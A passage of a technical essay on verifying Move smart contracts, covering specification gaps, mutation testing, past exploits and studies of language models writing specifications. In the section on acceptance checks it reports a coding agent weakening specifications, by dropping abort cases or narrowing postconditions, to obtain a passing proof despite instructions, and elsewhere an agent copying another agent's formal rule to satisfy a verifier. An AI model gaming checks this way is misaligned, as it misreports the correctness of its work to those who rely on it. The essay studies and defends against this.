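Any mistake that makes the charge too low violates this clause. However, the clause multiplies several variables together, so the proof is harder for the solver than the one for `checked_shlw`.

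### The withdrawal check missing at Thala

The Aptos exchange Thala lost $25.5 million in November 2024. In *Explained*, Behnke (2024) attributes the loss to a contract that apparently did not check whether users were withdrawing more tokens than they had staked. According to Thala's statement in ForkLog's *Hacker Returns $25.5 Million to Thala in Exchange for $300,000 Reward*, an update introduced the fault. The developers recovered the assets through a deal with the attacker.

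If Behnke's account is right, one line would have covered the fault:

```
aborts_if amount > staked(user);
```

The prover would have rejected the update, unless someone had also rewritten the abort conditions to match the new code.

### What partial specifications still rule out

An incomplete specification can still rule out a whole class of faults for every possible input. A developer who worked with Asymptotic gives the example of a rule that a swap should never return more value than the user put in. This property would rule out draining a pool through any rounding error in a swap. The exchange Balancer lost $128 million in November 2025, and Check Point Research traced the loss to imprecise pool arithmetic. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) attributes it to rounding in the wrong direction. Trail of Bits had reviewed Balancer's code three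 times in 2021 and found similar errors, but the version in its first review didn't yet contain this one. Balancer's contracts are written in Solidity, not Move, and its formula might have been too hard for a prover to handle automatically.

A narrow property can also rule out re-entrancy attacks, in which a contract sends money before updating its records and the recipient's code calls it again to withdraw the same money. A common defence sets a lock when a function starts and refuses further calls until it finishes. In *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense*, Iskander (2026) proved in Lean that the lock works in a model of the lending service Compound. Iskander also showed that a safe function from another lender, Aave, satisfies the security property, while a copy with one deliberate fault fails it. The proofs assume that the models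 match the Solidity code.

In Move, a complete list of abort conditions rules out code that succeeds when it should abort or aborts for an unlisted reason. Park and colleagues note that these conditions cover permissions, invalid inputs and unexpected stored states. They also report that the prover handles abort conditions very smoothly and almost always points directly to a missing one.

Abort conditions don't restrict what a function does when it succeeds. The transfer that pays `0xBAD` aborts in exactly the same cases as the correct one. A list of abort conditions derived from the code also leaves out any check the code is missing. Park and colleagues derived some specifications from existing code and comments, but based others on security requirements from an audit.

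Supply rules exclude a different class of bugs. Park and colleagues required every function in the Aptos coin module to leave the supply unchanged, except those that mint or burn coins. Because the rule lists only the exceptions, it also applies to matching functions that developers add later. A new function that accidentally increased the supply figure would fail verification.

This rule compares the recorded supply before and after a call. A faulty function inside the coin module could create a coin without updating the record, and the rule would still hold. To catch that, a specification would have to link the record to the sum of all coins. Aptos documents a way to keep that sum as a running total in a specification, but notes that the prover doesn't yet implement the statements that update it.

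Theft usually leaves the token supply unchanged as well. The attackers at Cetus and Thala took tokens that already existed, so both attacks would have satisfied even a perfect supply rule for those tokens.

Bartoletti and Lipparini cite evidence that logical errors in contract code cause the vast majority of losses from real attacks. Many of these errors make a particular contract depart from its intended behavior, and a general rule about supply or re-entrancy won't exclude them. Someone has to write clauses for that contract, such as a limit on how much each Thala user can withdraw.

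## How can gaps in a specification be found?

A developer can look for missing clauses by breaking the code on purpose. If the prover still returns "proved" for the broken version, the specification doesn't cover whatever the change affected. This method is called mutation testing, and programmers first used it to find weak spots in test suites.

### Mutation testing step by step

Equilibrium, a blockchain engineering company, built two mutation tools for Move with support from engineers at Aptos Labs. `move-mutator` produces the altered copies of the code, called mutants, and `move-spec-test` runs the prover on them. The documentation, eigerco's *move-mutation-tools*, describes the process:

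1. Run the prover on the original code to confirm that it meets the specification.
2. Create the mutants, for example by replacing one operator with another. The specification stays the same.
3. Run the prover on each mutant. Testers call a mutant "killed" if the prover finds an error in it, and say that it "survives" if the prover accepts it.

Every survivor is a possible gap. Equilibrium gives this example of a division function and its specification:

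```
fun div(x: u128, y: u128): u128 {
  assert!(y != 0, 42);      // 42 is the error code
  x / y
}

spec div {
  aborts_if y == 0 with 42;
}
```

One mutant replaces `x / y` with the remainder, `x % y`, so for 17 and 5 it returns 2 instead of 3. The mutant survives because it aborts in exactly the same case as the original and the specification doesn't constrain the result. Adding `ensures result == x / y` closes the gap.

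Other operators would not have exposed this gap. If a mutant adds, subtracts or multiplies, the result is sometimes too large or too small for an unsigned 128-bit number, as with 3 − 5. The mutant then aborts although `y` isn't zero, and the prover rejects it because the specification doesn't list that abort. The prover therefore rejects three of these four mutants even though the specification doesn't restrict the result at all, and a tool that tried only one of the four, chosen at random, would usually miss the gap.

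Running the prover on every mutant can be slow, so the documentation recommends testing one module or function at a time. Certora also uses mutation testing for Solidity, with mutants from its own generator, *Gambit*.

### What mutants revealed about Diem

Equilibrium tried its tool on the Diem Payment Network, the contracts behind Diem's payment system. Several mutants survived, and proof engineers confirmed that they showed gaps in the specification, but Equilibrium doesn't say how many.

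In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu tested the specifications of the same contracts with a separate tool called FAST. It found 404 places in the code that it could change and tried one random change at each, as well as some combinations. Sixteen of the altered versions still passed verification. Thirteen of these revealed omissions in the specifications, which Diem's developers then fixed, and the other three were harmless.

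One specification failed to require that an account's sequence number increase by 1 after every transaction. The number protects against replay attacks, in which someone submits an old signed transaction again. FAST changed the 1 to 0 in the code, so the number never increased, and the prover still accepted the code. The repair was one `ensures` clause requiring the new number to equal the old one plus 1.

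An existing unit test compared the sequence number before and after a transaction, so it failed on this mutant. FAST uses tests this way to interpret surviving mutants. If a mutant passes the prover but fails a test, somebody probably wanted the original behaviour and left it out of the specification. Tests identified eight of the 13 omissions, four of them only after Diem had improved its testing setup. Ji and Xu had to recognize the other five by hand.

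### Harmless survivors and misleading rejections

A mutant can survive because it behaves exactly like the original. One of the three harmless survivors changed `>=` to `>` in code like this:

```
tracked = if (amount >= tracked) { 0 } else { tracked - amount }
```

The change affects which branch runs only when the two numbers are equal, and both branches then give 0, so no correct specification could reject this mutant. The other two harmless survivors each changed one of two zeros that the code multiplies together, so the product was still zero.

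Equivalent mutants always survive, so they may take up much of a reviewer's time even if they are rare overall. *KBSpec* (2026) reports that a manual check of a Java benchmark found only 3 equivalent mutants among 232, after a filter had removed others. But *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied mutation testing to 794 Dafny programs, and a manual check of 284 survivors found only five weak specifications.

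A rejected mutant can be misleading too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes 33 mutants of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. With an empty specification, the verifier still rejected 9% of them, because it couldn't prove an unrelated range check in the altered code. With an exact specification, it rejected only 94%, because the other two mutants were equivalent to the original. In Move, a change inside a loop can make the loop invariant false, and the prover then rejects the mutant even if the function's specification allows its result.

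Mutants that time out should be counted separately. If a tool counted them as killed, a specification could score well because the solver was slow. Trail of Bits treats timeouts as inconclusive when it uses mutants to evaluate test suites. A developer can rerun these mutants with a longer time limit.

### Why killing every mutant isn't enough

The specification of `transfer` rules out the obvious mutants. A mutant that adds coins to the sender's balance instead of subtracting them violates an `ensures` clause, and one that weakens a balance check violates the list of abort conditions. But the prover accepts the version that creates coins for `0xBAD`. A tool that swaps operators and constants would never produce that version, because such a tool doesn't add payments to other accounts.

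Different kinds of mutants expose different gaps. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tested model-written postconditions against two sets of mutants, one made by fixed rules and the other by language models. Of the postconditions written by Claude 4.5, 29% killed every mutant in the fixed-rule set, but only about 21% killed every mutant in both sets. The mutants written by language models therefore exposed gaps in more than a quarter of the postconditions that had passed the fixed-rule set.

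Some gaps appear only when a tool makes two changes to the code together. In s2n, Amazon's library for encrypted connections, FAST disabled a validity check with a pair of changes. The verifier rejected the first change alone but accepted the two together. Ji and Xu also tried changing every pair of locations in the Diem contracts, but found no new gaps.

Mutation testing treats the existing code as correct, which is its most basic limitation. A specification with the wrong overflow limit copied from Cetus's `checked_shlw` would score well, because the prover would reject mutants that changed the limit.

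### Proving that only one result is possible

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) replace the mutation score with a proof where they can. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

To prove that a specification is strong, the tool generates a small program that calls the function twice with the same input. The verifier uses only the function's specification, so if it can prove that the two results are equal, the specification allows only one result for each input. The original specification of `div` would fail this test because it allows the two calls to return any two numbers. With the added `ensures` clause, both results must equal `x / y`.

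If the proof fails, the tool looks for a mutant that passes the verifier, then runs it and the original on generated inputs. A difference in their outputs proves that the specification is weak and that the mutant isn't equivalent to the original. For example, one function calculated how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returned 0 passed the verifier, although the original returned 462 for one ladder.

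Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 Dafny methods as strong or weak, 91% of them automatically. They found 3,323 weak specifications, including many that the original benchmarks had labelled strong.

They did not try the method on Move, but it could help with the `0xBAD` problem. A Move version would need to compare storage as well as return values. Without `modifies` clauses, two calls to `transfer` could leave a third person's balance at different values, so the proof would fail and reveal the gap.

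A strong specification can still require the wrong result, and a specification can be weak on purpose. For example, the four conditions on the market maker's pricing function deliberately allow many formulas.

### Specification coverage

Fu and colleagues estimate how much code a specification covers by deleting random parts of the code and running the prover again. If the proof fails, they count the deleted part as covered. If it succeeds, the specification didn't depend on that part. Developers often measure a test suite by the share of code lines it runs, and this method approximates that measure for specifications, which don't run.

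In one example, a function adds two pairs of numbers and returns both sums. If the specification describes only the first sum, the prover still accepts the function after a tool replaces the second sum with 0. The tool then gives the deleted code to the language model that wrote the specification and prompts it to improve the specification.

Coverage is a rough measure because even a weak clause can make the proof fail when a line is deleted. Suppose a clause requires the sender's balance to fall whenever the amount is above zero, but doesn't specify by how much. The proof fails if the tool deletes the subtraction, so that line counts as covered, but code that subtracts twice the amount would still pass.

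A low number of warnings from the check is weak evidence that a specification is complete. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the check found uncovered code in only 66 of 1,071 trials, usually after a single assertion had been deleted. They conclude that specifications good enough to pass the prover were already comprehensive. But these specifications lacked about 18% of the clauses that experts had written for the same functions. The missing clauses were mostly abort conditions.

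### Working from requirements

Park and colleagues also approached the problem from the other direction when they verified the Aptos Framework. Together with their audit firm, they wrote down security requirements in English for over 40 modules. For each requirement, they recorded how critical it was, how the code implemented it, and whether an audit, tests or a formal proof enforced it. One requirement for the coin module looks like this, slightly reworded:

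| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Only minting and burning affect the supply of a coin |
| Criticality | High |
| Implementation | Only the mint and burn operations change the total supply |
| Enforcement | Formally verified in `TotalSupplyNoChange` |

`TotalSupplyNoChange` requires a call to leave the recorded supply unchanged. A single rule applies it to the functions of the module:

```
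apply TotalSupplyNoChange<CoinType> to *<CoinType>
  except mint, burn, burn_from;
```

The documentation links each formally verified requirement to the clauses that enforce it, which is known as traceability. A reviewer can then see which requirements have no proof. The links also help when code changes. If someone adds a fourth function to the exceptions, a reviewer can look up the requirement and check whether the new function mints or burns coins.

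A link between a requirement and a clause doesn't show that the clause covers the whole requirement, so a person has to compare the two. `TotalSupplyNoChange`, for instance, misses coins that a function creates without updating the record. The rule also exempts the mint and burn functions, so they need their own specifications.

Park and colleagues found that the high-level requirements were hard to prove without detailed specifications of individual functions, and they derived many of those specifications from the code itself.

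### Independent specifications and outside review

A specification is less likely to repeat the code's mistakes if a second person writes it from the same requirements without seeing the code. Xu compares this to N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and compare the results. Written this way, even a specification that describes the same steps as the code can reveal errors.

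Ji and Xu point out that an independent team could expose gaps by writing either new code or a new specification. Programmers might write code that meets the specification but behaves differently from the original. Specifiers might write a condition that the original code meets but the first specification doesn't require. Hiring such teams is expensive, and mutation testing is a cheaper, partial substitute.

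Accounts differ on how independent Diem's specifications were. Dill and colleagues describe a team that specified its own code, while Ji and Xu describe a dedicated group of formal verification experts. Either way, the specifications had at least 13 gaps.

Silva and colleagues describe a similar gap that outside researchers, Fonseca and colleagues, found in IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca's team turned off the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the program still passed verification.

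Human reviewers make mistakes too. In one of the benchmarks that Silva and colleagues checked, 20 of the 218 hand-written labels were wrong, and 19 of those 20 described a weak specification as strong. Reviewers also have limited time, so Xu recommends concentrating on public functions and invariants about stored data. Diem's global invariants changed little over time, which suggests that they were closer to the real requirements than specifications that changed whenever the code did.

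Separate AI agents could write a second specification with less effort, but only if they work independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent turns a text's eligibility rules into a Dafny specification and another writes the code. The second agent can call the first agent's formal rule directly, which satisfies the verifier without an independent reading of the text. The researchers search for such calls and exclude those cases from their main result. Move code can't call specification functions, but an agent that sees the specification could still copy its logic. Two agents could also misread a request in the same way.

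### Requirements that nobody has thought of

Mutation testing and specification coverage can reveal a requirement missing from the specification if the code already meets it, as with Diem's sequence number. They can't reveal a check that is missing from both the code and the specification. If Behnke's account of Thala is right, the contract had no limit on withdrawals, so a tool would have had nothing to change or delete.

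Testing whether a specification allows only one result can raise a new question, such as what should happen to a third person's balance. The test wouldn't have helped at Thala if the specification had said that users always receive exactly the amount they request, because that specification allows only one result, even though that result is wrong.

To find a requirement that is missing everywhere, someone has to think about the contract's purpose and how people might abuse it. Writing requirements with auditors, commissioning an independent specification and asking outsiders to review the contract are all opportunities to do this. For instance, an auditor who knows how attackers exploit the order of trades could ask why a market maker has no minimum payout. But these methods depend on what the people involved know, and none can prove that the list of requirements is complete.

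## How well do language models write Move specifications?

Language models can write specifications that pass the Move Prover for most of the functions researchers have tried. Two studies have measured this, one in 2025 with a small model and one in 2026 with much stronger ones. In both, the models wrote the specifications from finished code instead of a statement of what the code should do. Such specifications are easier to prove but give a gate much less information.

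### MSG's separate agents

The coverage check that deletes random pieces of code is part of MSG, a specification generator built by Fu and colleagues. MSG divides the writing among four agents, all running the same language model with different instructions. One looks for abort conditions, one lists the storage the function may change, one writes `ensures` clauses, and one writes loop invariants if the function has loops. A fifth agent then merges their work into a single specification, because two agents may have declared the same name.

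Before using a model for the abort conditions, MSG runs the prover with the clause `aborts_if false`, which means the function never aborts. If the proof succeeds, MSG keeps the clause, because no stronger abort clause is possible.

The prover then checks the merged specification. If the check fails, the model summarizes the error message and suggests a repair, and MSG adds ready-made advice for common errors. The agent responsible for the faulty clause gets all of this and tries again, for up to five rounds. In one case, a function changed a setting on a stored object, and the first draft didn't say that the function aborts when the object is missing. The prover's message pointed to the line that aborted, and the next draft included the condition.

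Fu and colleagues tested MSG on 357 functions from Aptos's libraries, using OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tried simpler designs, in which one prompt asked for every kind of clause at once:

| Design | Functions with a verified specification | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, prover feedback | 300 | 84% |
| Four agents, no prover feedback | 253 | 71% |
| One prompt, prover feedback | 191 | 54% |
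| One prompt, no prover feedback | 147 | 41% |
| One prompt, no feedback or guidance on Move | 137 | 38% |

Feedback also made the specifications longer. With it, the four agents produced 876 verified clauses, compared with 590 without it.

A function counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt would probably be somewhat below 84%. The test excluded functions that Aptos's developers had marked `verify = false`, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. Only 17 of the functions had loops, and MSG found working invariants for 14 of those 17.

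### How MSG compares with experts

Experts had already specified many of these functions. Fu and colleagues split the expert specifications into 620 clauses and checked, by hand or with the prover, whether MSG's specifications implied each one. They implied 509, or 82%. MSG's specifications implied every expert clause for 86% of the functions it had specified in the two standard libraries, but for only 64% of those in the more complicated Aptos Framework.

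The model tended to miss abort conditions in functions with deeply nested calls. Many of the specifications that missed these conditions probably passed because they had no `aborts_if` line, so the prover accepted any abort behaviour.

MSG also wrote 291 clauses that the experts had not: 130 `ensures` clauses, 86 abort conditions and 75 `modifies` clauses. Fu and colleagues count these as clauses the experts had missed. The prover accepted them, so they are true of the code. But the experts may have left some out on purpose, and a clause can be true without describing anything the developers wanted.

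The 57 failures had several causes. The model called functions that didn't exist or that specifications can't use, made type errors, and passed the wrong number of arguments. Some functions, with many nested calls or branches, were too complicated for it.

MSG wrote placeholders for these functions, including `exp`, which calculates e^x through a long series of multiplications and shifts. The placeholder for `exp` has an `[abstract]` clause that requires the result to equal `spec_exp(raw)`, where `spec_exp` is a function with no definition. Because the clause is abstract, the placeholder can pass even if `exp` calculates the wrong number. Fu and colleagues don't count placeholders as successes, and a gate shouldn't count them either.

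The expert specifications were public, so o3-mini may have seen some of them in training. It is unclear how much this affected its results, although its 38% score without guidance suggests that memorization alone didn't help much. The 2026 study avoided this problem by choosing functions that had no published specification.

### Weakest preconditions

The 2026 study also tested whether a mechanical method could take over part of the writing. The method calculates weakest preconditions, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees a given outcome. This function, which adds a deposit to a balance after subtracting a fee, is short enough to work through:

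```
fun credit(balance: u64, amount: u64, fee: u64): u64 {
  let net = amount - fee;
  balance + net
}
```

Suppose the outcome we want is that `credit` returns without aborting. The analysis starts at the last line and works backwards. If M is the largest 64-bit number, it goes like this:

```
Before the last line:    balance + net ≤ M
                         (otherwise the addition aborts)

Before the first line:   balance + (amount − fee) ≤ M
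                         (net replaced by its value)
                         and fee ≤ amount
                         (otherwise the subtraction aborts)
```

The last two conditions together are the weakest precondition. The stricter condition `fee == amount` would also guarantee that the function returns, but it would exclude many calls that succeed. Since `credit` aborts exactly when the weakest precondition is false, the analysis can write a complete list of abort conditions. Replacing `net` in the returned expression gives the `ensures` clause:

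```
aborts_if fee > amount;
aborts_if balance + (amount - fee) > MAX_U64;
ensures result == balance + (amount - fee);
```

None of this requires a language model. If the code has an `if`, the analysis follows both branches and combines the results. A loop is harder because the number of passes to work back through is unknown. The analysis needs a loop invariant, and without one the specification it derives puts almost no constraint on what the code does. This is why `pow` needed a language model as well as the analysis.

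Aptos Labs' tool runs the analysis on the prover's simplified bytecode, where copies have already replaced the references. It then translates the conditions back into source-code terms so that people can read them.

### An agent with and without the analysis

*Combining Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference for Move* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) compared three ways for a coding agent to write specifications. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, it had to run the weakest-precondition analysis first and then add invariants in a fixed order. In the third, it could use the analysis at any time.

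The test set had 26 functions, 24 of them from Aptos's public code, including trading, account and stake-limit modules. Half the functions had a loop that needed an invariant. The test used two models from the same family, the frontier model Sol 5.6 and the cheaper Terra 5.6. Each model tried each function four times in each of the three ways, for 624 runs in total. The agent received finished specifications for any functions that its target called, so it never had to specify a whole module.

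### The acceptance check

An agent that has to obtain "proved" can cheat by weakening the specification. In earlier work with Anthropic's Claude Code, Grieskamp and colleagues found that the agent often dropped an abort case or narrowed a postcondition to get past a hard proof. They prohibited this repeatedly throughout its instructions but still occasionally caught it doing so.

For the 2026 comparison, they therefore ignored the agent's own claim of success. A fresh process, running outside the agent's workspace, checked the following:

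- The package compiles, and the prover verifies everything it was supposed to verify.
- The bytecode is the same as before. Otherwise, the agent could change the code to fit an easy specification.
- All edits are within the permitted scope.
- The specification doesn't switch off verification, allow unlisted aborts, use empty postconditions or invent preconditions.
- The required kinds of clause are present.

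The agent could run the same check while it worked and fix whatever the check rejected. All 624 runs eventually passed.

Passing doesn't show that a specification is complete, so the researchers had also prepared six mutants of each function, each of which broke one requirement. The prover rejected all six when it checked them against a handwritten specification. The agents never saw the mutants. After each run, the prover checked the mutants against the agent's specification, and the run counted as complete only if the prover rejected all six.

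| Way of working | Complete with Sol 5.6 | Complete with Terra 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 103 of 104 | 97 of 104 |
| Analysis in a fixed order | 98 of 104 | 97 of 104 |
| Analysis when the agent chose | 98 of 104 | 98 of 104 |

Of the 624 runs, 591 were complete. In 25 of the other 33, the prover accepted at least one mutant, and in the remaining eight it timed out on a mutant. The acceptance check alone would have admitted all 33 specifications.

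### What the incomplete specifications missed

Thirteen of the 25 failures came from one function, `partition`, which reorders a list in place so that the items meeting some condition come first. If the condition is "less than 3" and the list is [5, 1, 7], a correct result is [1, 5, 7]. The result [1, 5, 5] also puts the 1 first, but a second 5 has replaced the 7. In every failed run, the specification didn't require the result to be a rearrangement of the input, so the prover accepted a mutant that overwrote an item instead of swapping it with another. If the list held bids or withdrawal requests, the mutant could erase one customer's entry and duplicate another's.

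The sorting example earlier needed the same clause. The clause is short but hard to prove, because the prover needs lemmas about rearrangements that the weakest-precondition analysis can't supply. Terra 5.6 failed on `partition` in 10 of 12 runs, and Sol 5.6 failed in 3 of 12. The two models did about equally well on the rest of the test set.

Another 11 failures, all in runs that used the analysis, came from two functions that search a list and leave the loop early. The agent wrote invariants about the part of the list already searched, and the analysis derived a specification from them. The agent accepted this specification once it passed the prover, although it didn't fully cover what happens when the loop stops early. Agents working alone let no mutants through on these two functions, though with so few cases the difference could be partly chance. Still, an incomplete clause may well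 look finished if it comes from a sound analysis and passes the prover.

The analysis was more useful for saving money. The average cost per run ranged from 16 to 35 cents. For functions without a difficult loop, the analysis derived the whole specification and the agent only had to check it, which cut the cost to 36–60% of what the agent spent alone. Difficult loops raised the cost by 9–22% compared with the agent alone, because the agent still had to find the invariant and also had to read the analysis's output.

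These results come from single functions in one codebase, and Grieskamp and colleagues wrote the mutants, the reference specifications and the agents' instructions themselves. Having an agent attack the specification directly is a tougher test than using a fixed set of mutants. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent with access to the specification, the code and the verifier tried to write a wrong implementation that would pass. For one specification, 19 attempts reached the verifier and none succeeded, but an earlier version of the same specification had failed such a test.

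### A faulty transfer with a correct proof

If the existing code is wrong, a specification that rejects all six mutants can describe the fault too.

Here is another way to write `transfer`, in a simpler account module that has no limits on balances:

```
public fun transfer(from: &signer, to: address, amount: u64)
    acquires Account {
  let sender = Signer::address_of(from);
  let a = borrow_global<Account>(sender).balance;
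  let b = borrow_global<Account>(to).balance;
  assert(a >= amount);
  borrow_global_mut<Account>(sender).balance = a - amount;
  borrow_global_mut<Account>(to).balance = b + amount;
}
```

The function reads both balances before it changes either. This works for transfers between two different accounts, but if a user with 100 coins sends 100 coins to their own address, a and b are both 100. The function first sets the balance to 0 and then overwrites it with 200. The user has created 100 coins and can repeat the transfer to create more.

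A careful model, or the weakest-precondition analysis, could derive this specification from the code:

```
spec transfer {
  let sender = Signer::address_of(from);
  modifies global<Account>(sender);
  modifies global<Account>(to);
  aborts_if !exists<Account>(sender);
  aborts_if !exists<Account>(to);
  aborts_if bal(sender) < amount;
  aborts_if bal(to) + amount > MAX_U64;
  ensures sender != to ==>
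    bal(sender) == old(bal(sender)) - amount;
  ensures bal(to) == old(bal(to)) + amount;
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the first `ensures` clause applies only when the sender and the recipient are different. Every clause is true of the code, and the prover would return "proved". No assumption is false and no check is switched off. The specification would do well in mutation testing because it determines both balances and lists every abort condition.

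If a developer repairs the function by adding `assert(sender != to)`, it aborts for a reason that isn't on the list, and the verdict changes to "not proved".

The same thing can happen with any fault in the behaviour that the specification describes. If a tool correctly derives a specification from the code, the code meets it even if the code is wrong. The verdict is therefore no use in a gate meant to separate good contracts from bad ones. According to *SWE-Proof*, a specification that verifies its own reference implementation "has established almost nothing".

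A clause that comes from the intention works differently. Anyone who thinks about what a transfer is for could write that it must never make the sender richer:

```
ensures bal(sender) <= old(bal(sender));
```

The prover would reject the faulty function and could give a transfer to oneself as the counterexample.

### Do models describe the code or the intention?

A language model might recognize that a transfer shouldn't create coins and write the clause about the sender without being told. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) tested this kind of judgment in *Seeking Specifications*, using C programs and a specification language called ACSL. They planted a subtle bug in each of 50 programs and had DeepSeek-R1 write three specifications for each program. In 110 of the 150 attempts, the model's reasoning showed that it had noticed the bug.

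The model usually didn't act on the mistakes it had noticed in the code. In every reasoning trace the researchers examined, it decided to specify the code as given. One program was supposed to check whether a word is a palindrome, but it started one position too far to the right, so it compared the first letter with the end-of-text marker. The model pointed out the mistake and then wrote a specification for the faulty version.

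The researchers could change this by telling the model that the code might contain bugs and that it should specify the intended behaviour. The results are encouraging, but many of the programs were textbook exercises whose purpose is easy to recognize. On a group of more complex programs, the model detected the bug in only 9 of 30 attempts. A contract's purpose may also be harder to recognize, because its rules about who may withdraw what, and when, may not appear in any textbook.

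*Intent Formalization* (2026) provides further evidence that model-written specifications can catch real bugs. It reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

Even if a model's specification describes what the code is meant to do, a tool that requires a passing proof can change it to match what the code actually does. Fu and colleagues describe a function that creates an object and stores a counter for numbering later items. MSG's first specification required the stored counter to equal its initial value. The prover rejected this because creating the object already uses one number, and MSG changed the clause to the initial value plus 1. The change was correct because the code was correct. If the extra 1 had been a bug, MSG would have made the same change and written the bug into the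 specification. To find bugs this way, a tool would have to show the rejected clause to a person before rewriting it.

Another approach is to derive a function's specification from the code that calls it. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic had Claude Code write. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, but the keyword `nullptr` starts with none of them. When Claude Code specified the function from its own code, the specification repeated the mistake. A specification derived from the function's callers covered all standard keywords, and the tool found the bug.

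FM-Agent writes specifications in English and has a language model do the reasoning, so it doesn't prove anything in the Move Prover's sense. It confirms suspected bugs by running tests, and it found 522 new bugs in large systems that their developers had already tested.

The method could help with private Move functions such as `withdraw`, whose intended behavior can be inferred from the code that calls them. It is less useful for `transfer`, which users call directly. For such outermost functions, Ding and colleagues rely on the function's own code and on general knowledge, such as the published standard for C. A new contract usually has no such standard, so someone still has to say what the function is meant to do.

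### What inferred specifications are good for

An inferred specification is best used to support one that a person has written. A large contract also needs precise specifications for its small inner functions, which Grieskamp and colleagues describe as tedious to write by hand. A model can write these, leaving a person to decide what the contract should do.

The prover can still catch faults in the small functions. Suppose `withdraw` mistakenly takes twice the requested amount. The specification inferred from this code would be that the balance falls by `2 * coins`, and the prover would accept it. But when the prover checks `transfer` against a person's requirement that the sender loses exactly `amount`, the proof would fail. The prover catches the fault this way only if the person's specification covers the behaviour that the fault affects.

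Inferred specifications can also serve as documentation. A list of seven reasons to abort is easier to review than the same checks scattered over several functions. In the faulty `transfer`, the condition `sender != to` might lead a reader to ask what happens when the two are equal. But a specification that copies the code line by line is no easier to read than the code. Granberry and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 write such a specification for one program. When they gave it examples of the program's inputs and outputs, it summarised the behaviour in a few clear cases.

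Finally, the prover can use an inferred specification to detect later changes in behavior. If a model rewrites `withdraw` to use less gas, the prover can check whether the new version still meets the old version's specification for every possible input. This is useful when the old version has worked well for years. If the old version has a fault, though, the specification requires the new version to keep it.

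Automatically written tests have the same weakness. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and existing tools would have discarded those tests because they failed on the faulty code. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code.

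Most of the tests in that study didn't detect the difference between the two versions. A Move specification covers every input, so one that described the code's behaviour exactly would also enforce any faults in that behaviour. When an inferred clause blocks a change, a developer therefore has to check whether the old behaviour was correct. Aptos Labs' tool makes this easier by marking every clause it writes as `[inferred]`, so developers can tell which clauses people wrote.

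## How often is AI-written code wrong after a verifier has accepted it?

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written Move contracts are wrong after the prover has accepted them. Fu and colleagues and the later comparison of coding agents both started from finished code and judged only the specifications written for it.

The closest evidence comes from programming exercises in Dafny and Rust, and the reasoning behind those tests also applies to Move. Dafny, like the Move Prover, relies on Boogie and a solver (*MINIF2F-DAFNY*, 2025). With either tool, a proof covers only what the specification requires.

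The percentages for programming exercises don't carry over to smart contracts, where the rate could be higher or lower. A typical exercise is to write one function with a known right answer, whereas a contract keeps data between transactions and may hold money that strangers want to steal. But Move's invariants and complete lists of abort conditions can exclude faults that a single postcondition would allow.

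### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, first tested a method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. In this method, a language model solves a programming task in Dafny, the verifier checks the solution, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at every problem in three sets of exercises.

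On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had no general statement about the result to prove. Another 3.4% had an `ensures` clause that didn't refer to any predicate (a named condition that is either true or false) or function in the specification, and the remaining 1.9% had one that did.

A likely reason is the worked example in the prompt, which has no postcondition. Programs that follow it look roughly like this:

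```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)    // no ensures clause
{ ... }

method Main() {
  var r := Max([5, 3, 7]);
  expect r == 7;
}
```

Dafny tests the `expect` line only when the program runs. During verification it assumes the line is true, so it would still accept the program if `Max` always returned 0. Dafny does verify some other things, such as whether the method terminates. In Move, a function with no clauses of its own would have to satisfy little more than the module's invariants.

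Vempaty and colleagues object to using the acceptance rate as a measure of quality. They don't fault the method, which worked as Li and colleagues designed it.

They also ran the accepted programs on ordinary tests. The failure rates in the last column follow from their counts:

| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | Accepted programs that refer to the specification | Accepted programs that failed tests |
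|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 34.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 38.4% |

(The last column leaves out a few accepted programs that Vempaty and colleagues could not compile or run.)

The failure rate also depends on the tests. Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 6.5% failed the first test suite and about 22% failed the larger HumanEval+ suite, which exposed faults that the first had missed.

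These figures reflect the model's programming more than the proofs, because most of the programs had no postcondition that could have exposed a fault. Of the programs with an `ensures` clause, 80.2% passed the basic HumanEval tests, compared with 94.2% of the rest. The clauses did not necessarily cause the failures. The model may have written more of them for harder problems, and the comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

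### The ensures-binding check

Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick way to detect some of these programs. Their ensures-binding check looks at a method's `ensures` clauses, E₁ to Eₙ, and at the predicates and functions that a separate specification file defines. The method passes if

```
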